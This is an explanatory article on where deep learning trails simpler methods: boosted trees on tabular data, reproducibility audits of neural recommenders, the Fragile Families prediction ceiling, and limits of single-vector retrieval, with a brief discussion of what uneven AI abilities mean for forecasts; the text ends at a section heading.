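# Where deep learning trails simpler methods, and what uneven AI capabilities mean for forecasts

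## Tables, tree ensembles and neural networks

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, underlies almost every current system that recognises images, transcribes speech or writes text. For years it performed much worse on tabular data, the rows and columns of a spreadsheet or database. The best predictions usually came from gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, a method the statistician Jerome Friedman described in *Greedy function approximation* (2001).

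The gap was still wide two decades later. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with training sets of up to 10,000 rows, and found that the trees did better however much the networks were tuned. By contrast, *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets* (Kadra, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) reported that plain networks outperformed XGBoost, the best-known version of boosted trees, across 40 datasets once a search had chosen which of 13 training techniques to combine for each one. Practitioners mostly stayed with trees. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026), an overview of the field, describes boosted trees as dominant until networks pretrained on many other tables began to challenge them.

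Forecasters disagree about how much such weak spots matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AI will match people across the board, raises the concern that AI abilities may stay "jagged", with expert work on one task and failure on another, which would leave forecasters with no single quantity to track.

### What counts as tabular data

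A table for prediction has one row per case, one column per feature, and a column of labels, which are the values to predict for new rows. Here are five past loans from an invented lender.

| Loan | Income | Loan size | Job | Defaulted | Loss to lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $35,000 | $40,000 | salaried | yes | $12,000 |
| B | $28,000 | $15,000 | self-employed | yes | $8,000 |
| C | $52,000 | $20,000 | salaried | no | $0 |
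| D | $64,000 | $10,000 | self-employed | no | $0 |
| E | $90,000 | $25,000 | salaried | no | $0 |

The first three columns after the loan's name are features, and either of the last two can be the label. Predicting the yes-or-no column is called classification, and predicting the dollar figure is called regression.

A table's columns differ in type and scale, and their order carries no meaning. In *Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list both among the reasons why tables are hard for neural networks, along with missing entries, noisy values and imbalanced labels (most lenders have far more repaid loans than defaults). Not all data in a spreadsheet is tabular in this sense. A photograph can be stored with one column per pixel, but every column then records the same kind of thing, so Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded such datasets from their comparison.

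### From one decision tree to gradient boosting

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which predicts the average label of the training rows that land there. To predict the loss column, a one-question tree might split the loans by whether income is below $45,000. Loans A and B land in one leaf, which predicts $10,000, and C, D and E land in the other, which predicts $0. To grow a tree, the algorithm tries the possible cut-points in each column, keeps the one that reduces the squared error most, and repeats the search within each resulting group.

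A tree this small makes crude predictions. A tree with enough questions to give each loan its own leaf would reproduce the table perfectly but probably predict the next loan badly, because it would have overfitted, matching chance details of only five loans. Combining many trees addresses both problems. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. Boosting grows trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the combined prediction of the earlier ones.

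Here is boosting on the loss column, with one-question trees. It follows Friedman's recipe for squared error.

1. The first guess is the average loss, $4,000, for every loan.
2. Subtracting the guess from the actual loss gives the residuals: +$8,000 for A, +$4,000 for B and −$4,000 for each of the others.
3. The first tree predicts these residuals, not the losses themselves. The best single question turns out to be the one about income. Its leaves hold the average residuals, +$6,000 for A and B and −$4,000 for C, D and E.
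4. The algorithm adds only a fraction of the tree to the running prediction. This fraction is the learning rate, here 0.5. Loans A and B move up to $7,000 and the rest move down to $2,000.
5. The residuals are now +$5,000, +$1,000 and three times −$2,000. The second tree asks a different question, whether the loan is above $30,000, because separating A from the rest now removes the most error. Its leaves hold +$5,000 and −$1,250, and the algorithm again adds half.

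| Loan | Actual loss | First guess | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 | $9,500 |
| B | $8,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 | $6,375 |
| C, D, E (each) | $0 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,375 |

The average miss falls from $4,800 to $2,400 after the first tree and to $1,650 after the second. The prediction for loan B gets slightly worse in the second round because the tree groups it with three loans that lost nothing, but a third tree would split on income again and raise B's prediction. For a new applicant who earns $80,000 and wants to borrow $35,000, the predicted loss is 4,000 − 2,000 + 2,500, or $4,500. No past loan combined a high income with a large sum, so the estimate comes from adding the trees' separate adjustments.

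The "gradient" is the slope of the error. If *y* is the actual value, *F* is the current prediction and the error is (*y* − *F*)²/2, the error falls fastest when *F* moves in the direction of *y* − *F*, which is the residual. Friedman generalised this by computing the slope for other measures of error and fitting the trees to it. For a yes-or-no label, each tree in effect fits the difference between the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and the probability predicted so far.

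Gradient boosting can be much more accurate when it takes small steps. In Friedman's simulation with 5,000 rows, full steps (a learning rate of 1) did best after 15 trees, with 48% of the error of the best constant guess. A learning rate of 0.06 lowered that to 32% but needed 326 trees. Friedman called this a mystery at the time. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are later, faster implementations of gradient boosting, and *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists all three among the methods with consistent advantages in practical use.

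### Neural networks and inductive bias

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Kadra and colleagues used networks with nine layers of 512 units, or roughly two million weights.

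Training begins with random weights. The computer predicts the labels of a batch of rows, measures the error, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it thousands of times. Boosting also reduces the error in steps, but each step adds a tree and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, whereas each step of network training can change every weight.

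Data alone never determine which rule a method should learn. In the loan table, "expect a loss if income is below $45,000" and "below $50,000" fit equally well, and so do countless stranger rules. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of these rules before it has seen any data. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) write in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that a strong bias reduces the number of examples needed but makes the method less flexible, and that a bias that does not suit the problem makes the result worse.

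A convolutional layer, for many years the standard building block of image networks, applies one small set of weights to every patch of neighbouring pixels. This assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image. Both assumptions are largely true of photographs, so the layer works well on them. If the pixels were shuffled in the same way in every photograph, the layer would lose its advantage, even though the images would still contain the same information. In the loan table, income is not "next to" loan size in any useful sense, so the layer would have no such advantage even before the columns were shuffled.

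For tables, that leaves the fully connected layer of an MLP, in which any input can interact with any other. Battaglia and colleagues class its inductive bias as very weak. A decision tree has a definite preference for sharp steps along one column at a time, and experiments that deliberately altered tables suggest that this preference suits many of them. It will not suit every problem. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) states the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, that no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose and that any algorithm will generalise better on some kinds of data than on others.

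### How researchers compare methods

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must choose before training starts, such as the number and size of trees, the learning rate, or the number of layers in a network. Tuning means trying many combinations of these settings and keeping the best. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark of 51 tables, ran most methods with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives.

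Boosted trees are already an ensemble, a combination of many models, but ensembling in benchmarks usually means a further step of blending the predictions of several differently tuned versions of one method, or of several methods. Erickson and colleagues found that individual methods generally did best with both tuning and blending, so a comparison that allows both for only one side is unfair.

A fair test uses held-out data, meaning rows that played no part in training. Tuning also needs a separate set of validation rows, because the best of 200 combinations of settings owes part of its lead to luck, and only fresh test rows can show how much. Many benchmarks use cross-validation, in which they split the table into, say, three parts, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

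A **random split** holds out randomly chosen rows for testing. A **temporal split** uses earlier rows for training and later ones for testing. For example, a lender might train on loans made through 2024 and test on loans made in 2025. A **grouped split** holds out every row for certain entities, such as all the loans from one branch, to measure how well the model predicts for a branch it wasn't trained on.

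The right way to split a table into training and test data depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two analysts with the same card transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions and can use a random split. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and needs a temporal split, because a random one would let the model exploit patterns from the period it is supposed to predict, inflating its score. All 51 tables in TabArena use random splits. BeyondArena, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond IID*, has 142 tables, of which 103 use random splits, 21 temporal and 18 grouped, according to *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026). The choice of split can change which models do best. In the first BeyondArena results, pretrained networks led on small tables with random splits, while boosted trees and conventionally trained networks led on grouped data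 and on very large tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the report on a newer pretrained network, describes those remaining gaps as much smaller.

Errors on different tables are in different units, so several benchmarks count wins instead and convert them into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one method's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A method with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

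Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so each leaderboard fixes a reference point. BeyondArena sets XGBoost with default settings at 1000. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1518 for Seldon, a pretrained network, on BeyondArena's random-split tables, which implies that it beats the reference on about 95% of them. Its advantage may be large, but Elo doesn't account for margins, so a method that is slightly better on nearly every table gets the same rating as one that halves the error. XGBoost with default settings is also easier to beat than a tuned version.

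### From a method to an AI system

These measurements show how well a certain kind of model does when trained on a certain table under certain rules. An AI system in use is not tied to one method. A language model that can run code can predict loan losses by fitting boosted trees in a few lines and reporting their output, though leaderboards of tabular methods don't measure whether it does so sensibly, with the right data split for the job. The networks also lost to other software on these tables, not to people, and no loan officer works through 10,000 rows by eye. The no-free-lunch theorem suggests that any given method will always trail on some kind of data, so a gap alone is weak evidence about AI as a whole. A stronger worry is gaps that persist in whole systems, tools included, on work that people do well. Even there, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*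 argues that if general AI means expert-level performance on every task, uneven abilities don't invalidate the definition and show only that AI has not yet passed the human level everywhere. How long the last gaps will take to close, and whether a lag on tables helps predict that, are empirical questions.

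## When is a simpler method really ahead?

Some published leads for simpler methods disappear when other researchers repeat the comparison more carefully, and some ties are due to limits in the data rather than in the methods. Distinguishing these cases from real deficits in deep learning requires a stricter definition of "behind" than most papers use.

### What it means to trail

One method trails another on a task if it scores worse on a stated measure, by more than chance would explain, when both have the same training data, the same test data and comparable tuning effort. The result applies only to that task, measure and amount of data, because a network that trails on 1,000 rows can lead on a million.

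Comparing methods on the same data also requires that neither was trained on the test cases, which is hard to guarantee for pretrained networks that forecast time series. The performance measure needs checking too, because a badly calibrated one can give high scores to uninformative predictions, a problem in research on how cells respond to gene changes. Tuning effort can be comparable even when the number of trials differs, since a method with two settings needs fewer trials than a network with ten.

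A small lead can be due to chance. Suppose methods A and B classify the same 1,000 loans and disagree on 100 of them, with A right on 55 and B right on 45. A's accuracy is then one percentage point higher. If the methods were equally good, one would still lead the other by at least one point in more than a third of such tests.

### A false lead: neural recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, products or articles a person will choose, usually from records of what many people have chosen. One of the oldest approaches, the nearest-neighbour method, recommends items that attracted much the same people as the items the user already likes. By the late 2010s neural networks dominated research on the problem, and many papers reported that they outperformed older methods.

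In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) compared published neural networks with simpler methods. They found 18 relevant papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, but could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They reran those seven networks on the original data with the published settings, and tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. Six of the seven networks often lost to the simple methods.

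A network called SpectralCF beat every simple method by a huge margin on film ratings, but only on the train-test split its authors supplied, in which popular films were heavily over-represented among the test cases. On fresh random splits, SpectralCF put 18.4% of the relevant films in its top 20. The best simple method reached 29.1%, and a list of the most popular films, identical for every user, reached 18.5%. The developers of another network, MCRec, scored it with code that used the test results to pick the best training stage for each measure and calculated one measure in a non-standard way. A properly tuned nearest-neighbour method beat MCRec on all three measures.

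Weak baselines can also spread from paper to paper. Many later papers used a network called NeuMF as their baseline. On the film data, NeuMF put the right film in the top five in 54.9% of cases, ahead of the nearest-neighbour methods at about 49%. But SLIM, a linear method from 2011, reached 55.9%. A new network that beats NeuMF may therefore still do worse than a much older method.

The seventh network, Mult-VAE, was 10–20% better than the best simple method. But its advantage over SLIM was at most 5%, and on one ranking measure it had no advantage.

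Later audits had mostly similar results. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, widened the search to 26 papers and could reproduce 12. Only one of the 12 networks was clearly better than the non-neural methods, and only on one dataset. The field's main conference opened a track for such work in 2020, and Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, surveyed the track's first 51 papers. In the most cited of these, Rendle and colleagues (2020) re-examined NeuMF and found that well-tuned matrix factorisation, a standard non-neural method, did better. Said and Bellogín also found that the audits rely on a small set of datasets and test procedures.

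Many of the audited papers used only a few hundred thousand ratings, and a company with billions of clicks might see a different ranking. But the audits do establish that the published lead for neural networks on these benchmarks was mostly the result of weak comparisons.

### A tie at the ceiling: predicting how lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running American study to predict six outcomes for families when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household would face material hardship or eviction, and whether a parent would be laid off or take part in job training. The teams had thousands of variables on about 4,200 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers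 held back some of the outcome data for the final test.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, describes the teams' approaches as ranging from models based on social theory to ones that started from a large number of variables. For comparison, the organisers ran a regression with four variables, three describing the mother and one recording the outcome itself, or something close to it, at an earlier age. The best entries were only slightly better than this regression, explaining about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes.

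This can happen even to a perfect method. Eviction, for example, affected 6% of the families in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that the records divide families into a large group with a 4% risk (five-sixths of them) and a small group with a 16% risk, and contain no further clues. A method that assigned each family its group's exact risk would make the best possible predictions. The variance of the risks is 0.002 and the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564, so this ideal method would explain only 3.5% of the variation. A simple regression that found the two groups would do as well, and a neural network of any size could do no better.

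A tie of this kind isn't a weakness of deep learning, because nobody has shown that anything else does better. If a person or another algorithm had predicted the outcomes well from the same records, that would have been evidence of a weakness in the networks.

Still, a tie doesn't prove that no method could predict better. All 160 teams may have missed the same patterns, since 4,200 families are few when there are thousands of variables. Data on more families would help reveal those patterns, but it wouldn't capture events that happen after the last interview or that the survey never asked about. To learn why life outcomes are hard to predict, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 carefully selected families from the study at length. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, they concluded that the sources of unpredictability in these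 families' stories may apply broadly.

The limit on predictive accuracy also depends on what information was recorded. *Large language models predict cognition and education* applied language models to essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. The Challenge covered different outcomes, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it suggests that deep learning may contribute more by making new kinds of records usable than by improving predictions from an old survey.

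### A real deficit: one vector per document

Many search systems use a neural network to convert every document into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The network converts the query into a list of the same length. The system then scores each document by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and returns the documents with the highest scores. It can compute the document embeddings in advance, so the method is fast even for very large collections.

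The established alternative is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that uses no neural network. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It can also be seen as a vector method, but with a separate dimension for every word in the vocabulary.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked which sets of documents a vector system can return at all. In a small example of the difficulty, four documents each describe one person. Each document's vector has two numbers and a length of one, so each document is a point on a circle. Ana is at the top (0, 1), Ben on the right (1, 0), Cleo at the bottom (0, −1) and Dev on the left (−1, 0).

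A query (*x*, *y*) gives Ana a score of *y*, Cleo −*y*, Ben *x* and Dev −*x*. If Ana and Ben are the two who like apples, the query (0.7, 0.7) returns them. But suppose Ana and Cleo are the two who like chess. Both would have to outscore Ben and Dev. Since either *x* or −*x* is at least zero, *y* and −*y* would both have to be positive, which is impossible. Moving the points around doesn't help, because a query on a circle always returns two neighbours. Four documents form six pairs, but only four of those are neighbours. With 46 documents, a query could return only 46 of the 1,035 pairs.

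A third number per vector fixes the example. If the four documents sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a query pointing midway between any two of them returns that pair. In general, more documents and larger sets require more dimensions. Weller and colleagues proved a minimum for systems that must return every possible set of *k* documents out of *n* with a clear gap in score, 2γ, between the relevant documents and the rest. Each set needs its own query vector, these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and a space with *d* dimensions has room for only so many of them:

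C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. With 100 documents there are 4,950 pairs. For a gap of 0.2 the right-hand side is 11^*d*, so the system needs at least four dimensions. For sets of 1,000 out of a million documents, it needs at least 3,296 dimensions, while the largest research models use about 4,096.

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has two right answers, and nearly every possible pair of 46 of these people is the answer to some question. The scores below are recall, the share of the right answers that appear in the first 2 or first 100 results.

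| Method | How it represents a document | First 2 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | by its words | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever | one vector | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embeddings | one vector | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | one vector | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Promptriever was the best single-vector model over the first 100 results. BM25's advantage depends on the questions and profiles using the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a 46-person version with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below most of the neural models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read the 46 original profiles directly.

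#### Replies and fixes since

The deficit is real, but several replies in 2026 showed that a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the LIMIT scores. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) showed that 2*k* + 1 dimensions, or five for LIMIT, are always enough if the gap in score can be arbitrarily small. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) proved that the number of dimensions required grows with the size of the sets, not the size of the collection. Tiny gaps are fragile in practice, but *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) showed that even the largest achievable gap needs only on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions.

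The difficulty seems to lie largely in learning to turn a question into a good query vector. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors of existing models fixed and used the right answers to calculate a good query vector directly for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors found at least 95% of the relevant documents. The networks that produce query vectors from text rarely found more than half. On LIMIT, a single-vector model that had learned its training questions perfectly found 6.8% of the answers to new questions, while a fine-tuned model with one vector per token found 99.8%.

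Multi-vector models match each token of the query with the most similar token in the document and add up the similarity scores, so "quokkas" in a question can match "quokkas" in a profile that lists dozens of other things. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that for some search problems, single vectors must grow exponentially with the number of conditions in a query, while multi-vector representations grow only polynomially. The queries combine "and" with "or", like a search for a bag that is red or blue and also leather or canvas. On a shopping benchmark built on this pattern, multi-vector models scored about twice as high as single-vector ones, even after both were trained on it.

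By May 2026, the neural multi-vector system in *No More K-means* (2026) had reached 98.1% over the first 100 results, passing BM25's original score. Slow search has limited the use of multi-vector systems, but *LEMUR* (2026) reports a method about ten times faster than earlier ones. So LIMIT exposed a weakness of one representation that other neural networks don't share.

### The opposite error: under-tuned networks

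A careless comparison can also make the simple method look better than it is. The recommender audits may have this problem, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods afresh but mostly kept the networks' published settings. They considered this fair, since the original researchers had chosen those settings for the same data. That is reasonable if the researchers tuned their networks well, which they had every incentive to do but may not have done. In 2022 Petrov and Macdonald examined BERT4Rec, a widely used recommender network, and found that it fell short of its published results when they used the available code's default settings. It matched them only after training for up to 30 times longer. Comparing the default version with a well-tuned simple method would therefore have underestimated the network.

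In the LIMIT research, Weller and colleagues looked for the best that any embedding model could do by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the right answers, without using language. This took 12 dimensions for 46 documents, although five are enough in theory. Bangachev and colleagues found that another common training objective, the formula that defines which errors training should reduce, succeeded in far fewer dimensions, so the supposed best case partly reflected the limits of the training method.

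Fine-tuning results varied just as much. Weller and colleagues trained a single-vector model on questions similar to LIMIT's and got recall of at most 2.8% in the first ten results, which they took as evidence that unfamiliar material wasn't the problem. S and colleagues used a different model and training procedure and raised the figure from about 1% to about 40%, but their model's recall in the first 100 results on a standard web-search test fell from 63% to 38%. A multi-vector model gained more on LIMIT and lost only about one point on the web-search test. Better training therefore narrowed the gap considerably but didn't close it.

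The same question applies to tabular data, where plain neural networks did much better once a search had chosen their training techniques. A useful check is to plot each method's best score against the number of settings tried. If the network's best score is still rising when the search stops, the comparison ended too early to show which method is ahead.

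## Why tree ensembles beat neural networks trained from scratch on tables

Between 2021 and 2024, several research groups studied whether boosted trees beat neural networks on tables, and if so, why. They mostly tested networks trained from scratch, which start from random weights and learn only from the table at hand. Pretrained networks have since changed the rankings, so these findings describe the field at that time.

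### Networks that won on their own datasets

By 2021 several networks designed for tables had beaten boosted trees in the papers that introduced them. In *Tabular Data*, Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021) retested four of them: TabNet, NODE, DNF-Net and 1D-CNN. They took three datasets from each of the TabNet, NODE and DNF-Net papers and added two that none of the papers had used. 1D-CNN came from a data science competition and had not been tested on any of the 11. They tuned each method for 1,000 rounds on each dataset.

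The networks matched their published results on the datasets from their own papers but did much worse on others. TabNet, for example, had a lower error than XGBoost on all three datasets from its paper but on only one of the other eight. On 8 of the 11 datasets, XGBoost beat every network whose paper had not used that dataset. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best one, averaged over the datasets that were new to it.

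| Method | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.3% |
| 1D-CNN | 7.6% |
| TabNet | 10.5% |
| DNF-Net | 12.0% |
| NODE | 14.2% |
| XGBoost and the four networks combined | 2.3% |

Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggested that the home advantage may have arisen because researchers chose datasets on which their network happened to do well, or because they tuned it more thoroughly on the datasets in their own paper. The last row shows that adding the networks to XGBoost reduced its shortfall, so they must have picked up some patterns that it missed.

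### A larger comparison with stricter rules

Grinsztajn and colleagues chose their 45 datasets by written rules, which makes it harder to favour one method by accident. They required real-world data with at least 3,000 rows, at least four columns, and at least ten times as many rows as columns. They excluded time series and tables in which the features determine the label exactly, such as board games. They also dropped any dataset on which a linear model came within 5% of both a standard network and standard boosted trees, since such a dataset can't distinguish between the methods.

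The study removed missing entries, balanced the classes and dropped columns with more than 20 categories to keep the tasks comparable. Practitioners have to deal with all three problems, so the results don't show how the methods compare on raw business data.

The comparison covered three tree methods and four networks: an MLP, a ResNet and two transformers. A ResNet is an MLP with shortcuts that carry each block's input past that block. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) had adapted them to tables in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*. Their FT-Transformer turns each column's value into a separate vector before combining information across columns.

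Grinsztajn and colleagues tried about 400 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and the trees still led the neural networks by a wide margin at the end of the search. The gap was wider on tables with categories, such as job types, but most of it remained when all the columns were numbers.

The size of the gap is harder to state. *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks*, a summary of the research, reports that the best trees did 20–30% better than the best networks. This doesn't mean they made 20–30% fewer mistakes, because the original charts use a rescaled score that gives 1 to the best model for each dataset and 0 to a mediocre or poor one.

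Gorishniy and colleagues compared tuned trees with combinations of five tuned networks on 11 datasets. On California house prices, the FT-Transformer's typical error was about 6% larger than CatBoost's. When predicting from census data who has a high income, it classified 86.0% of people correctly, compared with 87.4% for CatBoost. Trees clearly led on these two datasets and one other. Networks did better on most of the rest, though the researchers cautioned that their choice of datasets slightly favoured networks.

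### Sharp steps in the data

To find out why trees did better, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tables and compared how much each method's performance dropped. They began with the relationship between features and label. In many tables, a small change in one column can greatly affect the label. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a simulated example in which a bank's decision tree approves applicants only if they have no existing loan, a balance of at least 10,354.50 and an age above 26.5. One more unit of currency can turn a refusal into an approval. A tree reproduces this rule with three splits. A network has to approximate each threshold with a steep slope, and training tends to favour gentler slopes.

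In the experiment, the researchers replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows:

new label of row *i* = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) × (label of row *j*) / Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)

The sums run over all training rows, including row *i*, which has a weight *K* of 1. The weight falls towards 0 for less similar rows. If a loan that defaulted (label 1) has two neighbours that were repaid (label 0), each with weight 0.5, its new label is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. A wider average smooths the pattern more. The test labels did not change.

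Even slight smoothing made the trees markedly less accurate but barely affected the networks, so it must have removed detail that helped predict new cases and that the networks had not been using. In a dataset on electricity prices, for example, a random forest picked up abrupt changes along the date column that an MLP missed. With only the two most important columns and default settings, the forest was right 85% of the time and the MLP 80%. Finding settings that let a network learn such patterns was hard but possible.

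This experiment used only the five most important columns of each dataset, because averaging over similar rows works poorly when there are many columns. So it can't show how much of the gap on the full tables came from sharp steps.

### Columns that carry no information

Many tables contain columns that don't help predict the label. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed columns, starting with the least important, and boosted trees lost little accuracy even when half the columns were gone. Trees trained only on the removed columns predicted poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative and not just duplicates of better ones.

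Removing useless columns narrowed the ResNet's gap with the trees and with the FT-Transformer, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. So useless columns explain part of the trees' advantage, at least over networks that resemble an MLP. A tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it, whereas an MLP starts with random weights on every column and has to learn from the data which of them to shrink.

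### Rotating the table

A deeper reason for this weakness is that an MLP has no built-in preference for the original columns. Suppose a lender's loans default exactly when the borrower's income is below average. The table below gives income and loan size for four loans, with 0 as the average. It then rotates the data by 45 degrees, which creates two new columns:

- *u* = 0.71 × (income − loan size)
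- *v* = 0.71 × (income + loan size)

| Income | Loan size | *u* | *v* | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −2.1 | 0.7 | yes |
| −1 | −2 | 0.7 | −2.1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | −0.7 | 2.1 | no |
| 1 | −2 | 2.1 | −0.7 | no |

No information has been lost, because income is still 0.71 × (*u* + *v*), but the tree's task is now harder. It could separate the defaults from the repaid loans with one question about income, but no single question about *u* or *v* will do that. With many loans, the boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase of small splits.

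An MLP unit that put a weight of 1 on income and 0 on loan size can compute the same value with a weight of 0.71 on each new column. Random starting weights are equally likely to point in either direction, so on average the MLP trains just as well on the new columns. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating both the training and the test data leaves its predictions unchanged, apart from differences due to chance.

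When Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated their datasets, the ResNet's accuracy stayed the same and the other methods got worse. The ranking reversed, with networks above trees and the ResNet above the FT-Transformer. This is strong evidence that the trees' lead depended on the original columns, each of which usually measures something meaningful, such as age or weight. *Back To The Roots* (2023) describes similar tests on particle-physics data. When the data were rotated and three noise columns were added, boosted trees did no better than chance, but neural networks still beat it.

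Ng had proved years earlier why such indifference is costly. Take a table with *n* columns in which only one matters, and the label is "yes" whenever that column exceeds some threshold. For any rotationally invariant method there is a problem of this kind on which a reliably low error rate ε requires at least

*m* = *c* × *n*/ε

training rows, where *c* is a constant. Doubling the number of columns therefore doubles this minimum, even if all the new columns are noise. A method that is good at selecting columns needs a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

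A method that assumes one column holds the answer chooses among *n* candidates, and each new row can rule out roughly half of the wrong ones, so about ten rows can be enough to pick one column out of 1,000. A rotationally invariant method also has to consider every weighted mixture of the columns, and specifying one of these mixtures takes about *n* numbers.

The theorem describes the worst case, but Ng found a similar effect in simulations with 100 training rows and one useful column. Ng compared two versions of logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no labels, that penalise large weights in different ways. One penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero, and its error stayed very low with as many as 1,000 columns. The other penalises the sum of their squares, which makes it rotationally invariant. As columns were added,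 its error quickly approached 50%, the same as guessing. Neither model is a tree or a deep network, so the weakness comes from rotational invariance rather than deep learning itself.

### Does the choice of method matter much?

McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, thought the debate between the two was overblown. They ran 19 methods on 176 classification datasets, with up to 30 combinations of settings each. On about a third of the datasets, tuning CatBoost improved the result more than choosing between the best untuned network and the best untuned boosted trees. Almost every method came first on at least one dataset and last on another. CatBoost had the best average rank for accuracy, at only 5.5 out of 19.

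This is consistent with the finding that trees are better on average, which McElfresh and colleagues also reported. Their datasets included many easy ones, on which simple baselines did about as well as anything else, whereas Grinsztajn and colleagues had removed such datasets. For a single new table, McElfresh and colleagues recommended trying a simple baseline and then a lightly tuned CatBoost, which is often enough. The harder datasets are more useful for studying what networks fail to learn.

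McElfresh and colleagues also looked for dataset properties that predicted whether trees or networks would do better. Trees did relatively well on tables with skewed columns or extreme values, unbalanced classes, or many rows for each column. Skewed columns are a problem for networks because a few extreme values, such as huge incomes, can dominate the weighted sums. A tree uses only the order of the values, so changing the largest income from one million to one billion doesn't affect it. But this can hardly explain the gap in the 45-dataset comparison, because the researchers reshaped every numerical column into a bell curve before giving it to the networks.

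Studies disagree on whether larger datasets favor trees. In the larger study, McElfresh and colleagues found that trees did better relative to neural networks on larger datasets. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that raising the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 rows usually narrowed the gap. Their test is cleaner because it varied the number of rows within the same datasets, whereas large and small datasets can differ in many other ways. McElfresh and colleagues also limited each method to 10 hours per data split, which may have held back slow networks on big tables. However, Grinsztajn and colleagues had few datasets large enough for their test, and they left a rigorous study to others.

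### Better networks

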